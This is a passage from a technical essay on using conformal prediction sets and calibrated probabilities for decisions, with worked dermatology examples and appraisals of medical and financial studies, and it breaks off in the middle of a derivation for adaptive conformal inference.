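An ideal Bayesian who knows nothing about the patient beyond the model's input needs only the probability of each diagnosis given that input. Similarly, a person who wants the best average outcome and sees only a calibrated forecast can do no better than act as if the forecast were correct, a classic result that Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) restate in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*.

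People with different losses can use the same forecast. A clinic with few specialists, which assigns a loss of 50 to a referral, would refer patients whose probability is above 5% instead of 1%.

Calibration does not make a forecast informative, though. Simeone gives the example of a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the base rate. If 2% of the skin service's patients had melanoma, a model that gave every patient a 2% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because the doctor would refer everyone as before.

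Calibrated probabilities for a long list of diagnoses are also hard to get because, as Hullman and colleagues note, the number of labelled cases required grows exponentially with the number of classes. Small errors can matter when some losses are large. If the model gives a group of patients a 0.8% chance of melanoma but 1.5% of them have it, the expected loss from sending each one home is 15, not 8, and the doctor should have referred them. A model's calibration error puts an upper limit on the extra loss from trusting it, but for many decisions the limit is loose.

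### Why a set does not settle the choice

A conformal prediction set does not rank its members. Suppose a set contains naevus and a mild condition, where missing the mild condition carries a loss of 20 and referral a loss of 10. Referral is worthwhile only if the mild condition has a probability above 50%, but the doctor may see the same set whether that probability is 25% or 60%. Hullman and colleagues conclude that there is no single best way to use a set for a person who cares about average loss.

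An ideal Bayesian could still use a set by learning how often each diagnosis accompanies it. The set's value then depends on the error rate. In the service where 2% of patients have melanoma, sets with a 90% target would contain only naevus for everyone, since that alone covers 98% of patients, and so would be worth nothing. With a 99% target, the fifth of patients at higher risk would get {naevus, melanoma}, the Bayesian would refer only those patients, and the sets would be worth 7.2, as much as the probabilities. Sets can never be worth more than the probabilities, because they are computed from them.

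### Strategies for reading a set

Hullman and colleagues formalise several ways in which a person might act on a set. Their example has three states, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the person sees the set {B, C} with 95% coverage.

The best of these strategies requires knowing how sets and outcomes go together. Imagine that a service has kept records of 1,500 past cases:

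| True state | Set was {A} | Set was {B} | Set was {B, C} | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 720 | 0 | 30 | 750 |
| B | 0 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| C | 45 | 0 | 205 | 250 |

The sets contained the true state in 1,425 cases, exactly 95%. The set {B, C} appeared 335 times, and the true state was C in 205 of them. Someone who knew these records and saw {B, C} would give C a probability of 61%, B 30% and A 9%.

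Few people will have such records, and the calculation also ignores the details of the case, which a doctor can see in the photograph. If the doctor knew exactly how photographs relate to diagnoses, a set derived from the photograph would add nothing. So a set can help only someone whose knowledge of that relation is incomplete.

A second strategy is to use the set to check a prior judgement. The person gives 95% of their belief to the states in the set and 5% to the others, keeping the prior proportions within each group. B was twice as likely as C beforehand, so B gets 2/3 of 95%, or 0.633, and C gets 0.317. A, which is outside the set, gets 0.05.

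This calculation is wrong here because conformal sets can overlap. In the table, the model recognises most B cases and gives them the set {B}, so the cases left with {B, C} are mostly C. The set {B, C} also leaves out the truth 9% of the time, not 5%. The calculation would be right if the states were divided into fixed groups that do not overlap. Suppose the groups were {A} and {B, C}, and the model named the correct group 95% of the time. Seeing {B, C} would then give no information about whether the state was B or C, so their ratio would stay at two to one, and Bayes' rule would give exactly 0.05, 0.633 and 0.317.

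In a variant of this strategy, the decision maker also treats answers similar to those in the set as plausible, as participants in one image-labelling experiment reported doing. For example, a doctor who sees {melanoma} might also consider other pigmented cancers.

A third strategy is to treat the set as the full list of possibilities and spread belief evenly over it, giving B and C 1/2 each and A nothing. The four sets of beliefs lead to different guesses:

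| Strategy | A | B | C | Share correct in the 335 cases with {B, C} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the set | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 9% (names A) |
| Check a prior judgement | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 30% (names B) |
| Spread belief evenly | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 46% (tosses a coin) |
| Know how sets and outcomes go together | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 61% (names C) |

The order of the middle rows depends on the invented records. Nobody who sees only the set can beat the last strategy on average. Hullman and colleagues point out that the other strategies can do better or worse than ignoring the set, depending on the setting.

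Economic models of limited attention provide another argument for sets. Checking a photograph against 1,000 possible labels takes so much effort that a sensible person might check only a few. A short set lets them focus on the plausible labels with no extra effort. The benefit should grow with the number of possible answers, so it is small for a service that distinguishes seven skin conditions.

### The max-min rule and its guarantee

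The max-min rule needs no probabilities. The person finds the worst outcome of each action across the answers in the set, then takes the action whose worst outcome is best. For the set {naevus, melanoma}, sending the patient home has a worst-case loss of 1,000 and referral has a loss of 10, so the doctor refers the patient. For {naevus}, sending the patient home has a loss of 0 and referral still has a loss of 10, so the doctor sends the patient home.

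Kiyani and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal for someone who wants to keep losses below a stated ceiling with high probability, rather than minimise average loss. People in finance call such a ceiling value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only, say, 5% of the time.

The rule gives each patient a ceiling, which is the worst loss the chosen action could have for any diagnosis in the set. The ceiling is 0 for {naevus} and 10 for {naevus, melanoma}. If the set contains the true diagnosis, the actual loss cannot exceed the ceiling. With 90% coverage, the loss therefore stays at or below its ceiling for at least 90% of patients on average. Kiyani and colleagues express this in terms of gains and call the guaranteed minimum a utility certificate.

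Their optimality result applies to someone who knows the set, the coverage rate and their own losses, but nothing else about the diagnoses. Such a person must allow for every population in which the sets have the promised coverage. If the error rate is below one half, no other rule based on the sets alone guarantees a lower average ceiling in the worst of those populations. Roughly, for any action the doctor chooses, there is a population in which the true diagnosis is always the one in the set that is worst for that action.

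A second, more surprising theorem shows that even a person who knew the population exactly, and who wanted the lowest ceilings on loss at a given confidence, could make the best possible choices by applying the max-min rule to a suitable set. Simeone's lecture notes contain a short proof for a single patient. Suppose the best action keeps the loss at or below *v* with 90% probability. The diagnoses for which that action's loss is at most *v* have a total probability of at least 90%, so they form a valid prediction set. The action's worst loss within this set is at most *v*, so applying the max-min rule to the set gives a ceiling at least as low.

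That ideal set can differ greatly from an ordinary conformal set. For the photograph whose ordinary set was {naevus, melanoma}, the best action at 90% confidence is referral, which has a loss of 10 whatever the diagnosis is. The ideal set therefore contains all four diagnoses that the model considered, which doesn't narrow down the diagnosis but is enough to choose referral.

The economists Andrews and Chen (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Certified Decisions*. They consider an analyst who recommends an action along with an upper limit on its loss, and prove that choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over some confidence set can match or improve on any such recommendation.

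### When the missing answer is the costly one

The guarantee covers 90% or 95% of cases and does not limit the losses in the rest. Suppose a photograph gets the set {naevus}, but 5% of patients with such photographs have melanoma. A doctor who follows the max-min rule sends the patient home, because the worst loss within the set is 0. Sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, compared with 10 for a referral. The loss is 0 for the other 95% of these patients, so the guarantee holds. Under this rule, the doctor would make the same decision even if the loss from a missed melanoma were a million.

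Andrews and Chen calculate an upper limit on the expected loss. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, a safe default has loss *C*, and the person abandons the default only when the ceiling is at most *C*. The expected loss is then at most *C* + α(1 − *C*), where α is the error rate. Dividing the skin service's losses by the largest, 1,000, gives a *C* of 0.01. With an error rate of 5%, the limit is 0.0595, or 59.5 in the original units, which is almost six times the loss from referring everybody.

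Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, replace the ceiling with the expected loss. They suppose that the true answer lies in the set with probability at least 1 − α and is otherwise as harmful as possible. The worst expected loss of an action is then

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if the loss outside is larger. The best rule is to choose the action for which this total is smallest. For the patient with the set {naevus} and α = 0.05, sending them home scores 0 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 and referral scores 10, so the doctor refers.

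With this correction and these losses, sending a patient home scores at least 1,000α whatever the set contains, so at any error rate α above 1% the doctor refers everyone and the sets don't affect the decision. The service would need a lower rate, such as 0.5%. At that rate it would need at least 199 calibration cases, because with fewer, every set would contain all the diagnoses.

Wang and Dobriban's proof also assumes that coverage holds for patients with any given photograph, which no method can guarantee for every population. They apply the rule to ordinary sets with average coverage and rely on experiments to show that it helps.

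### Too much caution, and a comparison with probabilities

The max-min rule can also be too cautious. If the mild condition with a loss of 20 when missed has a probability of 25%, the expected loss of sending the patient home is only 5, while referral has a loss of 10. But if the condition is in the set, the doctor refers, because sending the patient home could lead to a loss of 20. Wang and Dobriban's formula gives the same needless referral, because it starts from the worst loss inside the set.

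An investor would have similar trouble with the fund whose forecast return for next month was 0.8%, with a 90% interval from −3.3% to 4.9%. If cash pays a guaranteed 0.2%, the max-min rule favours cash. It does so whenever the lower end of the interval is below the return on cash, which is nearly always the case for most risky investments.

Both errors occur because a standard conformal procedure uses one threshold for both diagnoses, while the best decision depends on the probability of each diagnosis and the harm of missing it. Melanoma affects the decision when its probability is above 1%, and the mild condition does when its probability is above 50%. A doctor with calibrated probabilities would get both cases right.

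Kiyani and colleagues tested the two approaches on chest X-rays labelled as normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests, each scored from 0 to 10 for every diagnosis. Acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average score, but it meant doing nothing for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. The max-min rule, with sets designed for it and a 2% error rate, reduced that figure to below 10% and lowered the average score by less than 5%.

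The researchers take this as evidence of what goes wrong when people fully trust a model, but the problem may lie more in the scores. Doing nothing scored 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while ordering more tests scored 4 for a healthy patient and 8 for one with COVID-19. If those were the only two diagnoses and actions, doing nothing would be the better choice on average for any patient with less than a 43% chance of COVID-19, so a doctor who finds that unacceptable disagrees with the scores.

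Wang and Dobriban repeated the test with losses in place of scores, and then multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten. By the same calculation, more tests would then be worthwhile above about 6%. The max-min rule's average loss rose sharply at higher error rates. Wang and Dobriban's own rule almost eliminated the worst mistakes, and its average loss was close to that of the calibrated probabilities, which did best on average in both versions. The practical argument for a worst-case rule is that it gives some protection when the probabilities are wrong or somebody has understated the loss from a disaster.

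### Guarantees for each action

Like coverage, the ceiling in the max-min theorem holds only on average, so all the failures could occur among patients who receive one treatment, such as surgery. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) require coverage to hold separately for the patients who receive each treatment.

Calibrating separately for age groups is straightforward because ages are fixed in advance, but here the sets determine the actions, and the actions determine the groups. Zhu and colleagues solve this by adjusting a separate threshold for each action. Their sets always produce decisions with the promised guarantee but, unlike in the earlier theory, not necessarily the best such decisions. For example, if a specialised treatment works very well for a few clear cases, uncertainty near the boundary of that group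 can make the method choose a safe default instead.

All these results assume that the doctor's choice doesn't affect the diagnosis, but it does affect the outcome of treatment. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, give each action its own set of possible outcomes, and the person takes the action whose set has the best worst outcome.

Ordinary 90% coverage for each action is not enough in this setting. Suppose the sets for two drugs each wrongly omit a serious side effect for 10% of patients, a different 10% for each drug. A set without the side effect looks safer, so the rule selects the drug that will cause harm, and the set for the chosen drug is wrong for 20% of patients. Zheng and Jin require coverage of the outcome that follows the chosen action, and prove that the max-min rule is again optimal under that condition.

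The method first learns which action the rule will choose, then calibrates on past cases in which someone took that same action. It weights each case by one divided by the probability that the past decision maker would have chosen that action. The service therefore has to know or estimate these probabilities, which is easier with data from a randomised trial than with hospital records. The paper's real-data test used an email-marketing experiment.

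### Sets built around a stated loss

Another approach keeps the coverage guarantee and chooses which answers go into the set according to their consequences. Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, start with the running total of probability used in adaptive sets and add a running total of costs, such as the cost of the test that each diagnosis would require, multiplied by a constant. They tune the constant on one part of the data and set the threshold on fresh cases, because reusing the same cases would break exchangeability.

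Their second method handles costs that depend on the whole set. In dermatology, they used a cost that is lower when the diagnoses belong to the same branch of an expert's classification. For one image of squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the standard set had nine diagnoses, a mix of malignant growths, benign growths and conditions that are not growths. Their set had five, all malignant. Both sets included the correct diagnosis, but the second made the next step clear. Across several datasets and cost functions, these methods often reduced the cost by 60 to 75%.

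That cost describes the sets, so its reduction does not measure an improvement in treatment. A cost that only counts branches is equally low for an all-benign set and an all-malignant one, although the consequences of a mistake are very different. If melanoma requires the most expensive tests, a penalty on the running total of costs makes the method more likely to leave melanoma out, and average coverage does not prevent this. The stated loss has to include the harm of omitting a diagnosis as well as the trouble of listing it.

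For numerical outcomes, the corresponding field is robust optimisation, which chooses the decision with the best worst case over a region of possible values. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, note that an oversized region can make portfolios so defensive that they give up substantial returns. Their method learns a flat-sided region that extends less far in the directions where losses are large, then recalibrates its size on fresh data.

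These methods take the coverage rate as given, but a decision maker has no particular reason to want 90%. The economist Charles Manski described acting on a confidence set as if it contained the truth. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), he wrote that he expected it to be productive to stop fixing the coverage rate in advance. Hullman and colleagues suggest that the designer instead set a minimum standard for the decisions and then maximise coverage.

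A set built around a particular loss also suits only people who share that loss. A service and a patient who disagree about how bad a needless biopsy is would need different sets, but both could use the same calibrated probabilities. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether a single set could serve many risk-averse people with different losses.

### What the expert knows and the model does not

The argument for probabilities has rested on the assumption that the doctor has no private information, meaning relevant knowledge of the case that the model lacks. If that is true, it is usually best to let the model decide. Hullman and colleagues cite research going back to Paul Meehl's 1954 comparison of clinical and statistical prediction, in which statistical models on average outperform people with the same information. Services may still want a doctor in charge for legal reasons, but they often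 also suspect that the doctor knows something the model doesn't.

Suppose the model gives a photograph a 0.5% chance of melanoma, and 0.5% of patients with similar photographs do have melanoma. The expected loss is 5 if the doctor sends the patient home and 10 if the doctor refers them. Then the patient mentions that the mole has doubled in size since spring. If such growth is 12 times as common with melanoma as with a benign mole, whatever the photograph looks like, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 5.7%. The expected loss of sending the patient home is now 57, so a doctor who still acted on the calibrated 0.5% would make the wrong decision.

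An expert's private information is sometimes a reason to prefer sets, since a set leaves the final choice to the expert. But that information is harder to combine with a set than with a probability. A doctor who sees a 0.5% probability of melanoma can update it on learning that the mole has grown, but one who sees only {naevus} has no starting figure and can't tell whether melanoma narrowly missed the threshold or was never plausible. The coverage rate doesn't account for the mole's growth, and the service can't calibrate separately for patients with growing moles if its data don't record growth.

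The ideal signal would combine both kinds of information. Hullman and colleagues describe a predictor that is calibrated with respect to the doctor's judgement and the model's together, so that when the two disagree, the combined probability matches how often the outcome occurs in cases with that disagreement. Building one requires past cases in which the service recorded both the doctor's own prediction and the outcome.

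Without such records, even a rational expert may not know how much weight to give the model. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who can see how the model's estimates compare with their own but doesn't know how closely the model's estimates track the truth. If the person knew this, any new information in the model's estimates would be useful. Without that knowledge, they need a rule that improves on their own judgement for every level of model quality they consider possible.

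Such a rule exists if the model tracks the truth at least to some minimum degree and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. The person moves their estimate slightly in the model's direction wherever the model departs from what their own estimate would lead them to expect. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee survives only when

shared error < minimum link between model and truth × share of noise in the person's estimates,

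where the first two quantities are covariances. For an expert whose estimates are 10% noise, the shared error must be less than a tenth of the minimum link. The better the expert, the less room there is for a guaranteed gain.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's predictions with those of language models on forecasting and social science questions, and found that the errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on what other forecasters might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. If doctors and image models also tend to miss the same unusual melanomas, a doctor who uses a set to check a first impression will get false reassurance in those cases.

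*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) instead builds the expert's judgement into the prediction set. The expert first gives their own set of possible answers, and the procedure combines it with the model's information into a single set. Its safeguards include a limit on counterfactual harm, meaning the loss of a correct answer that the expert already had. The telehealth doctor would list the plausible diagnoses for each patient before seeing the model's.

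## Tests on past medical and financial data

The simplest way to test conformal prediction sets is to build them for cases whose outcomes are already on record. Researchers divide the cases into training, calibration and test groups, compute a set for each test case, then count how often the sets contain the recorded answer and how many answers each set contains. Nobody makes a decision with the sets, so the test puts no patient or investment at risk.

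If researchers assign cases to the calibration and test groups at random, the cases are exchangeable, and coverage should be close to the target for any model. Reaching a 90% target then mostly confirms that the code works. Set size, coverage within subgroups, and coverage on cases from another hospital or a later year are more informative. Tests on past data can't show whether a doctor or an investor would make better decisions with the sets. They also treat the recorded answer as correct, but in medicine that answer is often a judgement on which experts disagree.

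### Sets compared with several experts' labels

*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction sets with labels from several experts. It used 301 Pap smears, which are samples of cells from the cervix, from 294 women at a hospital in rural Kenya. An AI model picked out up to 24 small regions of each slide, and experts with at least 16 years' experience labelled them. The study used four categories: normal, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion and artefact. The same four experts labelled all 438 regions in the test set, which came from 25 slides. Their agreement was modest, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

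The researchers trained three networks and built prediction sets with three of the scores described earlier: the simple score (1 minus the probability of the label), adaptive sets and regularised adaptive sets. They counted a set as correct if it contained the experts' majority label. The ranges below cover the three networks, and set size is the average number of labels in a set, out of four possible labels.

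| Target coverage | Simple score | Adaptive sets | Regularised adaptive sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 89–93%, size 1.60–1.85 | 94–96%, size 2.08–2.27 | 97–98%, size 2.21–2.47 |
| 90% | 81–86%, size 1.25–1.46 | 91–94%, size 1.71–1.93 | 92–94%, size 1.71–2.02 |
| 85% | 75–79%, size 1.06–1.14 | 89–92%, size 1.57–1.69 | 89–92%, size 1.56–1.70 |
| 80% | 68–71%, size 0.92–0.95 | 86–89%, size 1.44–1.55 | 89–93%, size 1.54–1.82 |

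The simple score missed every target, by as much as 12 percentage points. With 1,441 calibration regions, random variation in the calibration sample should account for only about one point. The test regions probably differed from the calibration regions. High-grade lesions made up 9% of the test set but under 4% of the calibration set. Regions from the same slide also tend to resemble each other, so 438 regions from 25 slides vary less than 438 independent regions would. The adaptive methods came within a point of every target or exceeded it, but their prediction sets were larger.

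The researchers then compared each set with all the labels that the four experts had given the region. At the 95% target, the regularised sets included 78–79% of the experts' labels on average, but no expert had chosen 31–37% of the labels in a typical set. With the simple score, that share was lower (18–23%), but the sets left out about 30% of the experts' labels. Across all methods and targets, the set matched the experts' labels exactly for only about a third of the regions. Hagos and colleagues warn that clinicians may see the correct label in a set and assume that the others are plausible too.

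An exact match is a harsh standard, because the procedure is calibrated against one majority label and isn't designed to reproduce a panel's disagreements. It also counts a label chosen by one expert as much as a label chosen by three. The stray labels are a more serious problem, because a clinician may spend time or order tests to rule them out. A set can also have the right number of labels without having the right labels. For one network with adaptive sets, the number of labels matched the number of different labels the experts chose for 93% of the regions, but the labels themselves matched for only 29%.

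The size of the sets was also an unreliable warning of unsuitable images. When the researchers added noise to the test images, the sets grew for only one of the three networks. When they used images of bone marrow, which none of the networks had seen, the sets grew only for a different one.

### Coverage across patient groups and hospitals

The skin-lesion study, *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, was designed to compare uncertainty across age, sex and ethnicity. It used a Google image model on two image collections: ISIC, whose patients are mostly white, and ASAN, from a medical centre with Asian patients. ISIC had 1,488 calibration images, 4,654 test images and eight diagnoses, and ASAN had 985 calibration images, 1,274 test images and twelve diagnoses. The target coverage was 80%. Most ISIC prediction sets were short, but most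 ASAN sets had several labels.

The researchers report that coverage matched its target to within 0.19 percentage points for ISIC and 0.04 for ASAN. These gaps are suspiciously small, since chance alone would normally produce a gap of about one point for samples of this size, and a single ASAN test image accounts for 0.08 points. The researchers may have measured coverage on the same images they used to set the thresholds, which would make a close match automatic.

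To compare patient groups, the researchers counted how often the true diagnosis was among the two most probable labels. In ISIC this happened for 80–100% of the images of each diagnosis, in all three age bands and for both sexes. In ASAN, which has no records of age or sex, the range was about 70–90%. Because the prediction sets vary in length, these figures can't show whether the sets reached the promised 80% coverage for a given group, such as patients over 60. The comparison between white and Asian patients is also hard to interpret, since the two collections differ in their photographs and diagnoses.

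Mehrtens and colleagues measured coverage by diagnosis on the HAM10K skin images, using 500 calibration cases. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for naevi, the most common diagnosis, and below it for every other diagnosis, including melanoma. Marginal coverage permits this pattern, although a dermatologist would want higher coverage for melanoma than for naevi.

Mehrtens and colleagues also tested models on images from other hospitals. They trained networks to find tumours on tissue slides from three clinics in the Camelyon17 collection and calibrated on 1,000 images. Coverage held for new images from those clinics but fell below the target at two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it. The guarantee also failed on images from the original clinics when only the proportions of tumour and normal tissue changed. Every new hospital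 would therefore need its own labelled images, and they ask whether those images would be better used to improve the model.

### What a set can say when there are only two answers

Many medical questions have two possible answers, such as disease or no disease. The prediction set for such a question can contain either answer, both, or neither.

With the simple score, a set contains both answers when the model's probability of disease is in a middle band. If the threshold is 0.7, an answer enters the set when its probability is at least 30%, so every patient between 30% and 70% gets both. If the threshold is 0.3, which can happen when the model is accurate and the coverage target is low, an answer needs a probability of at least 70%, and the same patients get an empty set.

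A clinician who sees both answers learns that the model couldn't exclude either at the chosen error rate, but not which is more likely, because patients with predicted probabilities of 31% and 69% get the same set.

A set with both answers also can't be wrong. If no sets are empty, every miss falls on a patient who got a single answer:

error rate among single answers = share of all patients missed / share of patients given a single answer.

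With 90% coverage, about 11% of single answers are wrong if nine in ten patients get one, but 50% are wrong if only one in five does.

*Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* tested prediction sets for coronary disease on records of 297 patients, 60 of them used for testing, with a coverage target of 90%. The researchers repeated the split between training and calibration data 15 times and kept each answer that appeared in most of the resulting sets. The final sets contained the correct answer for 96.7% of patients, and 68% of patients got a single answer. Dividing the 3.3% of patients missed by 68% gives an error rate of about 5% among single answers. When the researchers repeatedly ran the whole procedure, coverage averaged 94.4%, with 97% for patients without the disease and 92% for those with it.

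They then grouped the 60 patients by predicted risk and by how often repeated calibration gave them a single answer:

| Predicted risk | Certainty | Patients | Had the disease | Average predicted risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | 16 | 15 | 86% |
| High | Low | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| Low | High | 28 | 2 | 13% |
| Low | Low | 12 | 7 | 48% |

The researchers emphasise the last row, in which seven of twelve "low-risk" patients had the disease. They argue that the sets reveal danger that a risk score hides. But the model's average probability for these patients was 48%, which would hardly reassure a doctor who saw it. The table is stronger evidence against reducing a probability to "low" or "high" than for adding a prediction set to the probability. With only twelve patients, the true rate in this group could be anywhere from about 32% to 81%.

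Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues (2026), in *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, used scans and blood tests from even fewer patients, 27, to predict whether advanced lung cancer would respond to chemotherapy combined with immunotherapy. They chose an 80% coverage target because a higher one would have put both answers in many more patients' prediction sets.

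Using measurements from before treatment, the best model's prediction sets covered the true outcome for 21 of the 27 patients (78%). The model gave a single answer for 24 patients, and 18 of those answers were right (75%). Taking the most likely answer for every patient was right 78% of the time, so the patients with single answers were not easier to predict than the rest. With blood tests from the third week of treatment added, coverage was 22 of 27 (81%) and 18 of 23 single answers were right (78%), while the most likely answer was right for 70% of all patients. Each patient counts for 3.7 percentage points, so these differences amount to one or two people.

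Yaseen and colleagues sensibly say that a set with both answers means the measurements don't resolve the question, not that treatment will fail. They recommend closer monitoring or further tests in these cases rather than a change of treatment. However, they replaced every empty set with a set containing both answers, so a clinician can't distinguish patients for whom both answers fit from those for whom neither fit well enough.

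### Passing uncertain slides to a pathologist

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on microscope slides. It can be added to various image models. TRUECAM screens out slides unlike the model's training data, discards ambiguous patches of the remaining slides, and then builds a conformal set for each patient. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat a set containing both cancer types as a reason to refer the case to a pathologist.

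The researchers trained and tested TRUECAM on 941 slides from a public cancer archive and checked it on 1,306 slides from another. With a 95% coverage target and an older image network, TRUECAM returned both labels for about 15 test patients and misclassified fewer than four, while the network alone misclassified 14. The network's 84% accuracy implies roughly 90 test patients, so about one in six got both labels and the average set had about 1.2 labels. TRUECAM misclassified about 4% of patients, within the 5% that the target allows.

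Comparing 14 errors with fewer than four favors the system because it leaves out the 15 unanswered cases, some of which the network alone would probably have classified correctly. The benefit to patients depends on how well pathologists do with the cases they receive, and the researchers did not test the system with pathologists making the final decisions.

A stricter target leaves more work for the pathologist. With a 99% target, a version without the patch filter was wrong for 1.9% of the patients for whom it gave a single answer, but it gave a correct single answer for only about 37 of the roughly 90 patients.

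The researchers also mixed in an equal number of slides that the model was not designed to classify. Without screening, coverage fell to 47.7% against the 95% target. No set made from the model's two possible answers can be correct for a slide that shows neither type of cancer, so coverage could not exceed 50%, and meeting the 95% target on the other half of the slides would give 47.5% overall. The sets probably worked as well as before on the lung cancers.

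Screening out 98% of the unsuitable slides raised coverage to 93.1% but also rejected 13.1% of the suitable ones. A further adjustment, which makes the sets larger when unsuitable slides are more common, kept coverage close to 95% for every mixture tested. Newer and larger pathology models were better at recognising unsuitable slides.

### Choosing which predictions to act on

Mehrtens and colleagues found several medical papers that rely only on the predictions for patients whose set has one label, even though the coverage guarantee doesn't control the accuracy of those predictions.

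*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) tested prediction sets on a screening dataset in which each candidate was either promising or not. At 90% coverage, about 90% of the sets contained both answers. Among the candidates whose set contained only "promising", about 80% were not promising. The formula for single answers explains this high error rate, since nearly all of the permitted misses fell on the few candidates whose sets contained one answer.

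Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, a 2026 project by Ying Jin, Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik at Harvard, presents StratCP, a method that controls these errors directly. The user sets an error limit, such as 5%, for the predictions doctors will act on. StratCP compares each new patient's score with the scores of labelled cases, then selects as many patients as it can while keeping the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong predictions among those selected, within the limit.

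The other patients, who are harder cases than average, get prediction sets. A threshold based on all calibration cases would be too low for them, so StratCP applies its selection rule to the calibration cases and sets the threshold using only those it would also have deferred. The 95% coverage then applies to the deferred patients as a group. A doctor can also supply a map of related diagnoses, which StratCP uses to favour sets whose diagnoses call for similar follow-up.

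The researchers tested StratCP on retinal photographs and on tissue slides from brain tumours. Across 39 eye conditions, it selected an average of 119 patients to act on, of whom 4.8% had a wrong prediction. Ordinary conformal sets selected 98, with an error rate of 4.0%. Both methods stayed within the 5% error limit.

The difference was larger for brain tumours. The researchers predicted mutations in the gene IDH, which help to determine the type of tumour. Among patients whom StratCP selected as having a mutation, 4.6% did not have one, compared with 9.6% for ordinary conformal selection. In a test on survival, 95.4% of the patients whom StratCP selected as likely to live at least 18 months did so, compared with 77.7% when acting on the model's most likely answer. StratCP found an average of 37 patients to act on, compared with 2 for ordinary conformal selection.

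This guarantee is closer than marginal coverage to what a clinic needs, because it applies to the patients whom doctors will treat based on a prediction. But it is still an average over patients and repeated use, and it requires labelled cases from wherever doctors will use the model. It also counts every mistake equally, so a 5% limit on mistakes means something different when the mistake is a missed cancer than when it is a needless follow-up visit.

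### Radiation doses throughout the body

Conformal methods have more difficulty when they must predict many values for each patient. A radiotherapy plan, for example, specifies a dose at every point in the body. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) built intervals for the predicted dose at each point, or voxel, in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*. They used data from 340 patients with head and neck cancer and held back 100, whom they randomly split 25 times into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing. Their model's average error was 2.5 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation, compared with the roughly 70 gray that the main tumour target receives.

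Calibrating on individual voxels would give millions of cases, but voxels from one patient are not exchangeable with voxels from another. The researchers therefore gave each patient one score. In one version, this was the patient's largest error anywhere in the body, so that the intervals would contain the true dose at every voxel for at least 90% of patients. Achieved coverage was 91%. The intervals were typically 44 to 56 gray wide on a scale clipped to 0–80 gray, which makes them almost useless for planning.

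The other version aims to cover at least 90% of the voxels in at least 90% of patients. It also reached its target, with intervals about 18 gray wide. Using separate thresholds for tumours, sensitive organs and the rest of the body reduced the width to 8.6 gray in tumours and 15.4 gray in sensitive organs. Scaling the intervals by how much 16 separately trained networks disagreed reduced these widths to 8.1 and 14.6 gray. This version allows misses at up to a tenth of the voxels, which could include those where a wrong dose does the most harm.

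Brodeur and colleagues say that the width of the intervals may limit their clinical use. The intervals are wide partly because the same patient can have several good plans. For example, a doctor may give a high dose to one of the two parotid glands, which produce saliva, to spare the other. Intervals that allow for either choice must include both high and low doses for each gland, so they also include a plan that gives a high dose to both, which no doctor would want. The researchers suggest that future guarantees cover clinically important properties of the whole plan instead of individual voxels.

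### Why market data break the guarantee

In the medical tests, randomly dividing the cases usually made exchangeability plausible. An investor can't divide days at random, because the forecast is always for a day after the data end. Market returns are also not exchangeable, because large price moves tend to follow large moves and calm days tend to follow calm days. Shuffling the days would destroy this pattern.

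If a model's errors follow a bell curve and an analyst sets a 90% interval using data from calm days, that interval will cover only about 59% of days in a crisis that doubles the typical error. Including past crises in the calibration data doesn't solve the problem. If one day in ten is turbulent, with errors three times as large, a single threshold that gives 90% coverage overall will cover about 95% of calm days and 48% of turbulent ones. The interval is therefore most likely to be wrong on turbulent days, when errors cost investors the most.

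### Adjusting the error rate after each miss

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a remedy in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method changes the error rate from day to day:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)),

where α is the error rate the user wants, α(t) is the rate used to compute the interval on day t, miss(t) is 1 if that interval missed and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, a miss on the first day lowers the working rate from 0.10 to 0.0955, which makes the next interval wider. A hit raises it to 0.1005, which makes the next interval slightly narrower. Nine hits cancel out one miss, so the working rate is stable when the interval misses one day in ten.

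The method has a guarantee that needs no assumption about the market. Adding up the daily changes gives

number of misses − αT = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / γ

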